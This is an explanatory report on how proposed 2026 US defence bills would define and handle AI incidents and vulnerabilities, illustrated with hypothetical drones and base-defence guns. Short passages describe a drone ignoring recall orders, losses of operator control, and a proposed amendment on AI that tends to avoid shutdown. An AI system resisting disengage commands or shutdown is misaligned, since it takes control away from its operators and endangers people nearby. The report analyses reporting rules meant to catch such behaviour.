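# How an AI incident is defined for military systems

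## What a definition of an AI incident has to settle

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial-intelligence system causes harm or, under wider definitions, nearly causes it. Governments collect reports of such events for the same reason they collect reports of aircraft failures and bad reactions to medicines: someone who sees many reports can spot a fault that no single user would recognise. In 2026 the US Congress considered extending this practice to the armed forces. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill both contain provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Department of Defense, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, noted, and a separate bill would put a duty on the department's suppliers. Those proposals are the occasion for the subject. (The department also uses the name Department of War, a secondary title under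 an executive order of September 2025.)

A duty to report incidents requires a definition of an incident, and nobody has to record an event that falls outside it. The definition also shapes what organisations monitor, classify and investigate, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

### From hazard to accident

Suppose an army base protects itself with a gun that uses a camera to recognise small hostile drones and fires unless its operator cancels the shot within a few seconds. In low evening sun, the recognition software mistakes the base's own survey drones for hostile ones.

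While the gun sits in a depot, the flaw is a hazard, meaning a condition of the system that could lead to harm. Then a unit installs the gun at a base where survey drones fly at dusk, circumstances in which the flaw matters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this a "situation". One evening there is a near miss when the gun locks on to a survey drone and the operator cancels a second before it would fire. A week later another operator looks away, the gun fires, and falling wreckage injures a soldier. Most people would call that an accident, Wei and Heim call it a "harm event", and the US military calls it a "mishap".

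Sources disagree about which stages of this sequence count as an "incident". Wei and Heim apply the word to both near misses and harm events, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. The cancelled shot is therefore an incident under Wei and Heim's usage but a hazard under the OECD's. The flaw in the depot has not led to any event, and the House bill has a separate term for it, "vulnerability".

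### Five choices

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Wei and Heim list seven dimensions, including the reporting system's purpose and the reporter's anonymity. For military AI, most of this reduces to five choices.

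**Which systems count.** Congress can limit a duty by technology, use or size, and a limit that looks administrative may exclude the systems that matter most. For example, in the related field of AI model assessment, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 defines a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users a year within the department, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Eighty of the imaginary guns, with six operators each, would have 480 users and fall below that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, might have only a handful of users.

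**Which events count.** Civilian definitions usually start from harm. The OECD's list covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. This approach is hard to apply to weapons because they are meant to cause harm. Read literally, the OECD wording would count every hostile drone the gun destroys as an incident, because the use of an AI system led to property damage. A military definition therefore needs a further test, such as whether the operators intended the result, whether the system stayed within its approved limits, or whether it obeyed the operators. The House bill has four criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough.

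The person on duty has to be able to apply whatever test the definition uses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to other security-critical sectors, where rules set out clear criteria and still cover events that cause no harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, counts some malfunctions as reportable even if they hurt nobody. How close a call must be to qualify as a near miss is harder to define.

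**How serious they must be.** A definition needs a threshold of seriousness, which lawyers call materiality. It can be a number of casualties, a sum of money, a duration or a judgement about severity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance set numerical thresholds for computer failures and add together failures that share a root cause. Adding failures together matters a good deal for software because every copy of the gun carries the same flaw, so five cancelled shots at five bases may each look trivial even though they come from one serious defect.

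**Who must report.** Mandatory reporting duties typically fall on businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). For a military system, the duty could fall on the operator, the unit, the office that bought the weapon or the company that built it. Each has different information. For example, the operator knows that a shot was cancelled, while the company knows that last month's update changed the recognition software. Wei and Heim give a civilian parallel in collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that 91% of these reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, mostly through one central channel, though at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

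A definition has to settle what a report can lead to, which may be a repair, a warning to other units, an investigation, a notice to Congress or a penalty. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from failures and holding someone responsible for them, and observe that few systems do both well because the two purposes require opposite designs. If a report can lead to a fine, the people who know most have a reason to stay silent. Civil aviation addresses this by investigating near misses under a no-blame principle. In an armed force, a commander can order a subordinate to report but may also write that subordinate's next evaluation, which gives the subordinate a similar reason to stay silent.

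### Too narrow and too broad

A narrow definition can delay the discovery of a recurring fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gun wrongly locks on to a friendly drone once in every 1,000 passes, and operators cancel the shot 19 times out of 20. Harm then occurs about once in 20,000 passes. If only harm is reportable, the first report comes after an average of about 19 near misses that nobody outside the units heard about. Spread over ten bases, that is about two per base, few enough for each crew to attribute them to something like the evening light. Taken together, the near misses would have been evidence of a recurring fault well before the injury, but they were never collected in one place.

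A broad definition fails in another way. Suppose the recognisers across the whole force classify 50,000 objects a day, most of them birds, and get 1% wrong. If every wrong output is reportable, the receiving office gets 500 reports a day and has to find the wrong lock on a friendly drone among them. A broad definition also makes reporting more burdensome. If the operator who rightly cancelled the shot has to fill in a long form and the unit faces an inquiry, the next operator may decide that there is nothing to report. A broad definition can therefore produce fewer of the reports that matter, particularly where reporting carries a risk of punishment.

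Grouping events by cause softens the trade-off by reducing the volume without losing the pattern. Using separate systems can also help. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with several aims may need several systems, such as a voluntary channel for learning and a separate one that can lead to regulatory audits. A near miss could then go into the learning channel with few formalities, while an injury would trigger a formal duty to report. Both approaches still require a definition of where each category begins.

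### What counts as artificial intelligence

These choices matter only if the machine is an AI system. Congress wrote a general federal definition of AI in 2020, now codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter. Its first sentence defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces. The second sentence describes AI systems as using inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, building models from those perceptions by automated analysis, and drawing on the models to "formulate options for information or action".

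Neither sentence mentions learning. The same section of the Code defines machine learning separately, as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems improve from data or experience without explicit programming. This implies that a system can count as AI without learning.

The gun's recogniser, a model trained on thousands of images, plainly qualifies. An older air-defence computer, with every rule written by hand, very probably does too. It combines radar returns into tracks, predicts each object's path, compares speed and angle of descent with its rules, and recommends targets to the crew. In automatic mode it also makes the decisions. The tracks are a model of the sky in any ordinary sense, and the list of targets is a set of options.

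A simple autopilot is a closer case. The pilot sets an altitude of 3,000 metres, and the device subtracts the altimeter reading from that figure and moves the control surfaces to close the gap. This arguably satisfies the opening sentence, since the device makes a decision that affects a real environment, but so does a thermostat. If the other sentence makes perceiving, modelling and formulating options requirements, the autopilot probably does not qualify, because one subtraction and one correction hardly amount to a model and a set of options. If that sentence only describes what AI systems typically do, the autopilot still qualifies. The stricter reading seems better, since otherwise the sentence would exclude nothing, but the text is compatible with both. A modern flight computer that estimates the aircraft's motion from many sensors and plans a path is much more likely to qualify on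 either reading.

The Department of Defense also has an older definition, in section 238(g) of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. It has five parts:

- systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
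- systems meant to think or act like a human;
- techniques, machine learning among them, that approximate a cognitive task;
- systems meant to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

Congress introduced this list with the word "includes", whereas the 2020 definition uses "means", so the list is open-ended. The air-defence computer fits easily, and the simple autopilot is more likely to fit than under the 2020 text. In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticises the wording as broad enough that it may take in conventional automation and rule-based software. He also notes that it sets no thresholds, for instance for "significant" oversight. An air-defence computer meets the oversight test in automatic mode but may not when the crew approves each shot, although other parts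 of the list would probably cover it anyway. The test therefore depends on how closely the crew was supervising, which an investigation may have to establish.

Dalton credits the 2019 definition with helping the department coordinate its AI work and track its spending. A broad definition does little harm for those purposes, but it causes more problems when every system it covers is subject to a reporting duty. A drafter who wants to cover only learned models would have to write that limit into the text.

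A definition also has to settle whether a system that only partly uses AI counts as an AI system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, adopted the 2020 definition and then counted anything that operates "in whole or in part using AI" as an "AI system". Under that wording, a gun that uses AI for only some of its functions is an AI system, and a jammed barrel might be an AI incident unless the definition of an incident also requires that the AI contributed to the event.

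### How a defence bill becomes law

The House and Senate provisions of 2026 are part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending but does not provide the money. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, it is attractive for measures that might not pass alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the usual process. The President sends a budget request early in the year. The House and Senate armed services committees hold hearings, and each drafts its own bill and amends it in meetings called markups, which the Senate committee generally holds in private. Each chamber then debates its bill and can amend it further. Ending debate in the Senate may require the votes of three-fifths of its members, normally 60. Negotiators, most of them from the two committees, merge the two versions, traditionally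 in a conference committee. Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the President. A definition can be changed or removed at any of these stages, and only the final wording is binding.

In 2026 the bill followed this route only partway. The House committee approved its version on 4 June and the Senate committee did so on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on 14 July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). By 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was preparing to attach the defence bill to a stopgap funding measure. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey,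 2026) reported that day that the package was still under negotiation and that its text might appear that weekend.

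## The House bill's four-part definition of a covered AI incident

The House's definition of a covered AI incident had four criteria in May 2026 and six by mid-June. The four-part version was in drafts for the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee, released those drafts in late May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The May text is simpler to start from, and the June version kept all four criteria almost unchanged.

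Section 1501 of the draft (House Armed Services Committee, 2026) would add section 2224b to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. It would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a single programme for the whole department to collect and analyse reports of "covered AI incidents" and "covered AI vulnerabilities", and to make sure the faults are fixed. The programme would apply to AI systems from development and testing through to use in the field. It has no minimum number of users, so it would cover all eighty of the imaginary guns that fell below the threshold for a "major" system.

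An event is a covered AI incident if an AI system does any one of four things:

- It causes "unintended operational, safety, or security harm".
- It operates outside "approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails".
- It "materially degrades mission performance or reliability" in a real-world or operationally representative environment.
- It operates in a way that, under reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have led to "significant" unintended harm of the same kinds.

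A hypothetical surveillance drone can illustrate all four parts of the definition. An army battalion flies the drone unarmed. Its software steers the aircraft, identifies vehicles in the video and sends their positions to an analyst. Its approval documents limit it to a 20-by-20-kilometre area and, between take-off and landing, to heights of 100 to 400 metres.

### Unintended harm

If a drone's software mistakes a groundsheet for its landing mat and the drone lands on a soldier's arm and breaks her wrist, that is unintended safety harm. A cracked propeller would arguably count too, because the draft sets no minimum for harm that actually occurs.

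Unlike the OECD's wording, the word "unintended" excludes ordinary combat from the definition. If the battalion's artillery uses positions from the drone to destroy an enemy rocket launcher, the battalion intended that harm, so it is not a covered incident.

The draft does not specify whose intention counts, what that person must have intended, or how to treat mistaken targets. Suppose the software labels a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher, and an officer who believes the label orders the guns to fire. The officer meant to destroy that vehicle but did not mean to kill a farmer. If intending to destroy the vehicle is enough, the harm was intended and the criterion does not apply. The criterion for potential harm would not apply either, since it also covers only unintended harm, and the guardrail criterion would apply only if the shot broke an approved rule. If intention depends on what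 the officer believed he was hitting, the harm was unintended. This reading suits the programme's purpose of finding recurring faults much better, because a misidentification may well recur.

Expected civilian casualties are harder to classify. A commander may foresee that a lawful strike on the launcher will injure people next door and approve it anyway. Many people would call those injuries foreseen but not intended. On that view, a strike that went as planned could be a reportable AI incident if software had picked the target.

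The harm criterion also requires an AI system to "cause" the harm, with no alternative such as "contribute to". Someone reluctant to report the farmer's death could argue that the officer caused it and the software only advised him. If that argument succeeded, the criterion would exclude a great deal of decision-support software, since a person usually acts on the software's output.

"Operational" is the vaguest of the three kinds of harm. If it included every drop in performance, the separate criterion for degraded performance would be redundant, and its limits would have no effect. Lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. On that approach, operational harm has to be something more concrete, such as a lost aircraft or a patrol that has to turn back.

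### Leaving the guardrails

A week later the drone flies two kilometres past the edge of its square, over uninhabited land closed to other aircraft, and turns back after four minutes. Nobody is at risk, and the analyst gets all the pictures. The flight is still a covered incident because the guardrail criterion requires neither harm nor the possibility of harm. The criterion also doesn't require the breach to be important, so flying 20 metres past the edge would count too.

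This makes sense because a drone that ignores its boundary over empty land may also ignore it over a town. If the limits are written down, this is also the easiest criterion to apply, since the crew can confirm a breach by looking at a map.

The draft does not define "guardrails" or specify who must approve them. If another battalion flies the same drone under papers that only tell the crew to use good judgement, the same four-minute flight breaks no approved limit and nobody has to report it. An office that writes detailed limits will therefore have more reportable incidents than one that writes loose limits, and its systems will look worse in the statistics even if they are safer. This kind of reporting duty works properly only if another rule requires the department to set limits.

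People who build language models commonly use "guardrail" to mean a filter or instruction that stops a chatbot from giving certain answers. MeriTalk reported after the committee's markup that the same House bill would speed up the deployment of AI models on the department's internal platforms. If filters count as approved safety guardrails, every forbidden answer a chatbot gives is a covered incident, even if the user notices immediately and closes the window.

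Tests raise a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory inside the department runs 10,000 simulated flights and the drone crosses its boundary in 2% of them. Read literally, the criterion would require the laboratory to report 200 incidents. The word "approved" might exclude these cases, since limits that an official approved for real flights arguably do not apply in a simulator. But the programme expressly covers development and testing, and the guardrail criterion has no exception for either.

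### Degraded performance

After a software update, the battalion takes the drone on a field exercise. It finds 11 of the 20 vehicles it flies over, where the previous version found 18. The drone hurts nobody and stays inside its limits. Most people would call the drop material, and the exercise resembles the conditions in which the battalion would really use the drone, so the event meets the degradation criterion. (The choice of a baseline is a harder matter, which comes up again with targeting software.)

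The degradation criterion is the only one that uses the word "materially" and the only one that depends on where the event happens. It would not apply if engineers had found the same drop by replaying old video on an office computer. That limit makes sense during development, when versions get better and worse from day to day and nobody relies on them. It is unclear whether a detailed simulation would count, because the draft does not define "operationally representative".

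The definition also requires that the AI system degrade the performance of the mission, and a system can perform badly without doing that. If soldiers on a nearby hill had reported the nine missing vehicles, the mission would not have suffered even though the software had done poorly. A crew that wanted to report the fault could cite the word "reliability", which might refer to the mission or to the AI system.

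The draft takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2020 federal text but never defines "artificial intelligence system". As with the jammed gun barrel, this leaves unclear whether a hardware fault counts. If the drone's battery fails in the cold and half the area goes unsearched, that is an AI incident only if the "system" is the whole aircraft and not just its software. The narrower reading is more useful because the armed forces already have channels for reporting battery failures, but the draft doesn't require that reading.

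### Harm that could have happened

The drone is flying at 300 metres, well inside its square, when it passes 20 metres beneath a helicopter that its software did not detect. The two don't collide, the drone has kept to every approved limit, and the analyst gets the pictures. This is still a covered incident, because the helicopter's crew could have been killed if the drone had been slightly higher.

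The bill requires potential harm to be "significant" but doesn't require this of actual harm. The difference is reasonable, because actual harms are limited in number and leave a record, while people can imagine endless harms that might have happened.

It is less clear how far the facts may be varied. Suppose the drone crosses the helicopter route at an hour when no helicopter is flying. A helicopter could foreseeably be there on another day, so the event arguably counts, though few pilots would call it a near miss. Or suppose engineers test an unfinished recogniser in an office and it overlooks a tank. That mistake could get soldiers killed in a war, and an army can foresee a war. If the facts could be varied that far, the criterion would cover almost any error in any setting, and the limits on the degradation criterion would be pointless. A workable reading would vary details such as timing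 or who was standing nearby but leave the activity unchanged, so an office test would still be treated as an office test.

Finally, the drone labels a hay bale as a truck, and the analyst sees the mistake and deletes the label within seconds. This meets none of the criteria, because the mistake did no harm, broke no approved limit and had no material effect on the mission, and the analyst checks every label before anyone uses it. So not every wrong output is an incident under the draft. But if the battalion later connected the drone directly to its artillery, with no analyst in between, the same mistake could send shells into a farmyard, and the crew would have to report it. Whether an error is reportable depends heavily on what the system is connected to, and the people who wrote the recognition software may not know that.

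### When operators lose control

None of the four criteria mentions the operator. Suppose the crew orders the drone home and it circles for six more minutes before obeying, still inside its square, at a permitted height and sending good pictures. A commander would want to know why, but the delay harmed no one and did not hurt the mission, so it would seem to fall outside the definition.

Of the two remaining criteria, the guardrail criterion applies if the approval papers require the drone to obey a recall order, as careful papers would. The potential harm criterion applies if ignoring the order could foreseeably have caused significant harm. This is easy to show for an armed drone, since the crew might have called off an attack after seeing a child near the target, but much harder to show for an unarmed drone over empty land.

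The May draft would probably cover most dangerous losses of control, but only indirectly. To show that a machine's failure to obey was covered, the crew would have to know what the approval papers contained or argue about what might have happened. The draft is weakest when a control fault first appears on a harmless machine. That is also the safest time to discover the fault, because armed machines may run the same control software.

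### Vulnerabilities

The draft calls a flaw like the one in the depot a covered AI vulnerability, which it defines as an "exploitable weakness, vulnerability, or systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component. The flaw must be able to materially affect mission performance, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk, or produce unauthorised or unintended behaviour.

Suppose a contractor's engineer discovers that a strip of reflective tape on a vehicle's roof makes the drone's software overlook the vehicle. Nobody has flown a mission against taped vehicles, so there is no incident to report, but an enemy could use the tape to hide its vehicles. This is a vulnerability in the computer security sense, a weakness that an attacker can use.

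"Systemic issue" appears to also cover faults that need no attacker, such as poor recognition in fog, but the draft's grammar leaves some doubt. If "exploitable" applies to all three nouns, poor recognition in fog counts only if an enemy can take advantage of it, which an enemy could probably do by attacking when fog is forecast.

The word "materially" limits only the effect on mission performance, so any safety risk or unintended behaviour counts, however minor. Language models sometimes produce false statements that nobody intended, so on a literal reading every language model in the department would have a covered vulnerability as soon as it was installed. One report per model might be tolerable, and even useful as an inventory, but a new report from every user who noticed the problem would not be.

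The vulnerability category also weakens the limits in the definition of an incident. The drop from 18 vehicles to 11 was not an incident when engineers found it on an office computer, but it may well be a vulnerability because it may be a systemic issue that could materially affect mission performance. The draft requires prompt reporting of both, and the possible responses are the same, so the classification would often affect only how the department counts the problem.

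The distinction matters more to the person making the report. An operator can see that a drone ignored an order, but an engineer may need weeks to find the weakness that explains it. If loss of control could be reported only as a vulnerability, the operator would have to wait for the engineer or guess at the cause. This is the best reason for including loss of control in the definition of an incident, even though a diagnosed control fault would already qualify as a vulnerability.

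### What happens to a report

The Secretary would designate one official to receive reports, put them into a standard form, look for trends, and issue guidance and alerts. The program would also need a way for the department to get timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. Without that access, an investigator might be unable to work out why the drone kept circling.

The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours or days. It also does not list who must report or set a penalty for failing to report. The Secretary would have to specify all of this by regulation.

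The official would sort each report by whether it needs a department-wide response, a response at the level of the program that bought or runs the system, or a local response. The categories don't depend on the harm done, so a harmless flaw in software that forty units use may need a department-wide response, while a fatal crash caused by one badly fitted antenna may need only a local one. For department-wide and program-level matters, the official would coordinate whatever remedies the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or restrictions on use. The draft prescribes nothing for local matters.

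The duty is stricter for Department-wide matters. The official must require a written corrective action plan and validation that the plan's measures are in place "before continued operational use". The draft does not expressly order anyone to stop using the system, but it is hard to see how else the official could comply. Suspending use of a drone that a battalion depends on in combat would be a serious step. The draft also has no waiver, although in the same set of drafts the committee proposed a validation requirement for quantum computers that the Secretary could waive case by case, with notice to Congress. Without a similar exception here, an official who wanted to keep a flawed but valuable system in use would have a reason to classify the problem as program-level. The draft also requires validation only of the plan's measures "if any", so a plan with no measures might satisfy the requirement.

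Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could all report through a protected process. The department could not punish a person who reported in good faith, or take action against that person's contract, on the basis of the report "alone". The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), warned that this may offer contractors less security than they hope for. Under this wording, if the drone's manufacturer reported that its own update caused the drop from 18 vehicles to 11, the department could not cancel the contract because the company reported. But nothing in the draft would stop it from cancelling because the update was bad, even if it learned of the fault only from the report.

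Two further gaps seem easier to fix. First, the ban on retaliation applies to the department but not to private employers, so an engineer whose company fired her for reporting the reflective tape would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Second, the ban covers people who report through the protected process, but the duty to report comes from a separate subsection. A soldier who reported the circling drone through the ordinary chain of command, on his commander's orders, would arguably have no protection under this section. The draft's instruction that the whole program should "emphasize non-punitive reporting" suggests that he should be protected, but it is much weaker than a ban.

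Congress would receive a report each year from 2027 to 2031 with the number and categories of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends, and any recommended policy changes. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. The drone's near miss with the helicopter would probably appear only as part of a total.

### From four criteria to six

The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 after a 14-hour session in which it considered about 70 amendments from members. The text it reported on 15 June, which Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reproduces, differs from the May draft in these respects:

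| Provision | May draft | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the bill | Section 1501 | Section 1502, behind a new section on data recovery |
| Guardrails | Approved safety, legal or mission guardrails | Adds "authorized parameters" |
| Disengage command | Not mentioned | New criterion: the system fails to respond to an operator's disengage command |
| Control and autonomy | Not mentioned | New criterion: the system operates in a way that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy" |
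| Purpose of the program | To identify recurring risks and failure modes | Expressly includes those that arise when people and machines work together |
| Annual report | Totals, trends and recommendations | Adds an account of each incident that kills or injures a service member |

The proposed US Code section number (2224b), the definition of a vulnerability, and the rules on responses and protected reports stayed the same.

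The phrase "authorized parameters" makes it easier to argue that a plain numerical limit, such as a maximum height, is enough, whether or not anyone would call it a guardrail. The criterion on disengage commands covers a machine that fails to respond to one, and requires neither harm nor a breach of the approval papers. It would cover the circling drone if a recall order counts as a command to disengage. The text is unclear on that point and does not specify how quickly a system must respond. If an enemy jams the radio and the order never arrives, the drone has literally failed to respond, although its software may have worked perfectly.

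The criterion on control and autonomy would cover many of the remaining cases, such as a drone that obeys a recall order after ignoring orders to change course for an hour. It applies when the behaviour raises concerns, but the text does not specify whose concerns or how serious they must be. This open standard suits voluntary reporting, where a worried operator should be able to report without proving anything, but it works less well for mandatory reporting because two honest operators could watch the same flight and disagree about whether the law required them to report it.

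In its annual report, the department would have to describe the system, the circumstances, the cause and any corrective action for each death or injury. These new details are useful, but they would be required only for members of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The soldier with the broken wrist would get her own entry, but the farmer in the lorry, a contractor's employee or an allied soldier would not.

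The House used the committee's version as the base text for floor amendments, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) page. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed by California congressman Sherman (2026), would have extended one of the bill's definitions to AI that may have certain properties, including a tendency to avoid being shut down. The amendment identifies its target only by page and line, so it is uncertain which definition it would have changed. It would fit at the end of the vulnerability definition, where it would have made a system reportable for how it might tend to behave. LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026) lists no separate debate or vote on the amendment, although the House also took up five packages of amendments.

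The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the reporting program was still in it. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the official catalogue entry for the passed version, lists section 2224b among the provisions of title 10 the bill refers to. Neither source gives the definition's wording or its section number in the passed bill, so the six criteria from June may have changed again on the House floor.

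### The argument about breadth

Wiley published its analysis on 2 June, two days before the committee met. It called the definitions "incredibly broad" and objected that they extend beyond computer security to "harms" the draft does not define. It also said it was unclear who would have to report. The June text addressed none of these objections, and its two new criteria made the definition broader.

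The complaint is partly right. The simulated flights and chatbot filters show that the guardrail criterion could produce many reports of trivial events, and the vulnerability definition has the same weakness. But the hay bale example shows that the incident definition has limits, and most of the excess reports would come from a few phrases that Congress could tighten. An exception for simulations would exclude the 200 overnight incidents but not the real flight across the boundary.

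Wiley also expects the program to affect the pace of AI adoption in the department, because companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if the government must then report their weaknesses. The firm gives no example of a company that withheld a model for this reason, but the draft gives the prediction some basis. The program covers systems "within the Department of Defense", so a manufacturer may have much to report if it lends an unfinished recogniser to an army laboratory, but arguably nothing if it keeps the system on its own computers. Better protection for contractors would reduce the incentive to withhold models more directly than a narrower definition would.

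One argument for a broad definition is that it lets people report what they saw and leaves the diagnosis to someone with the logs. The crew of the circling drone cannot tell whether the cause was the software, the radio or their own mistake. If a narrow definition required them to diagnose the fault first, many would reasonably decide that it was probably the radio and not report it. The official can sort the reports later, and since the draft imposes no fines, an unnecessary report mainly takes up time. A report may also be the only record of an incident. Wiley itself noted that no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents, and journalists and courts see less of a military operation than of a civilian accident.

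The argument for a broad intake seems stronger, provided that most reports take a few minutes to file. The draft leaves the reporting procedure to the designated official, whose guidance could let units send minor breaches in monthly batches or excuse them from reporting known flaws twice. In writing it, the official would also decide how much of the definition to enforce. If the guidance changed in 2029, the annual totals could halve without the systems becoming any safer, and the draft does not require the department to tell Congress about the change.

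## The Senate proposals and the outcome of the two defence bills

The House wrote one reporting programme for all of the department's AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead proposed a repository for incidents with lethal autonomous weapons and the software used in lethal targeting, in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The committee reported the bill on 15 June, the same day its House counterpart reported H.R. 8800. There are two related Senate bills. One, by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is about keeping weapons under human control. The other, by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, deals with when a weapon must break off an attack. None of the three Senate bills has a criterion, as the House text of June does, for a system that fails to respond to a disengage command or that "raises concerns" about control.

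### What the Senate repository would collect

Section 1647 would add section 4577 to title 10 of the US Code. The Secretary of Defense would have to keep a central record of "operational incidents, weapon system failures, unintended weapon system behaviors, or near-miss events" and set procedures that make reporting them compulsory. The procedures must include five categories:

- "operational malfunctions affecting the use of force";
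- "unintended or anomalous weapon system behavior";
- cases where a system selected or engaged a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), even if the attack never went ahead;
- "human-machine interaction failures affecting command or operator control";
- other safety-related events that the Secretary considers appropriate.

None of these requires harm or that AI caused the event. If the imaginary base-defence gun jams during a drone attack, the jam is a malfunction that affects the use of force, whether or not the recognition software is working. Under the House text, someone would first have to decide whether the barrel is part of the "AI system".

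The category for unintended or anomalous behaviour is the broadest. It has no threshold of seriousness, so a turret that twitches once at start-up would qualify. A crew can judge whether behaviour is anomalous by comparing what the weapon did with the manual or with test records. However, the category covers only weapon systems. A targeting program on a headquarters computer may not count as one, in which case its anomalous behaviour would have to fall under another category.

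The Senate's target-selection category handles near misses better than the House text does. If the gun locks on to the base's own survey drone and the operator cancels the shot, the event counts as an incident because the gun selected a target that the commander did not want destroyed. Under the House bill, the operator would have to show that the lock could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm. The Senate wording also makes clear whose intent matters, at least for target selection, because it refers to the commander's.

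The Senate bill defines target acquisition and target validation but not selection, so it is unclear what "selected" means. For example, the surveillance drone's software labelled the farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher. If the software selected the lorry by showing it to an officer, the strike belongs in this category, because the commander wanted launchers destroyed, not lorries. If the officer selected it by giving the order, the category may not apply, and the unit would have to report the strike as an "operational incident", a term the bill doesn't define either.

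A human-machine interaction failure can happen even when every component works. Suppose a hostile drone and a friendly drone approach the gun, and the screen reorders its list just as the operator presses "cancel", so she cancels the shot at the hostile drone instead of the friendly one. An investigator who looked only for a broken part would miss this failure, because the software worked as designed and the operator followed her training.

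The list begins with "including", so the Secretary can add categories but can't remove the four specific ones. The procedures must still cover near misses, which the list does not repeat and the bill never defines.

### Which systems fall outside it

The main limit on the repository is a subsection near the end of section 4577, which restricts the whole section to lethal autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities used in lethal targeting. The section therefore does not cover the battalion's surveillance drone when it flies beneath a helicopter, a chatbot that gives a planner false information, or a driverless supply truck.

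The bill defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if the operator can override it. The definition does not mention AI, so an old air-defence computer with hand-written rules qualifies if its automatic mode can choose targets and fire at them. For weapons, this is an advantage over the House text, because nobody has to decide whether such a computer is "artificial intelligence".

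"Lethal" is harder to interpret because the bill doesn't define it. The base-defence gun shoots at unmanned drones, so it may not be lethal if the word describes what a weapon is for. Reading the word as what a weapon can do fits a safety repository better, and the gun is plainly lethal in that sense, since falling wreckage has already injured a soldier and could have killed her.

The bill lists four software functions: validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it during the engagement, and working out the conditions and timing of the attack. Because they are joined by "and", the bill could be read literally as covering only software that supports all four. That would exclude the drone's recognition software, which helps to confirm what a vehicle is but does not calculate how to hit it. Requiring only one function seems more sensible, since the armed forces often buy these functions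 as separate programs. Even then, the same software mistake would count if the artillery was using the drone's positions but not if the battalion was only counting traffic.

Other parts of the Senate bill fill some of the gap but don't create a central record. Section 1642 requires security standards for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. By December 2027, those standards would have to include procedures for detecting and containing "anomalous behavior, or unauthorized action by an agent". Section 1653 requires exercises that test whether operators can question, override or disengage a weapon's outputs. Neither section requires an office to tell other units what went wrong.

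### What would happen to a Senate report

The Secretary would have to look for trends in the reports, share findings with the rest of the department and, where practicable, copy the practices of aviation safety reporting. The House programme adds corrective action plans and a check that the planned measures are in place before a system with a department-wide problem continues in use. The Senate bill has no such check, no deadline for reports, and no equivalent of the House's "covered AI vulnerability". The repository is meant partly to reveal software errors and weaknesses, but a flaw that an engineer finds in a depot may not be reportable until it causes an event.

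People who report would also have less protection. Operators would have a way to raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal", but this provision is in a passage on training and does not cover contractors. Until January 2037, the department would report to Congress each year on how it administers the section, but it would not have to include the number of incidents. The House's reports would end six years earlier.

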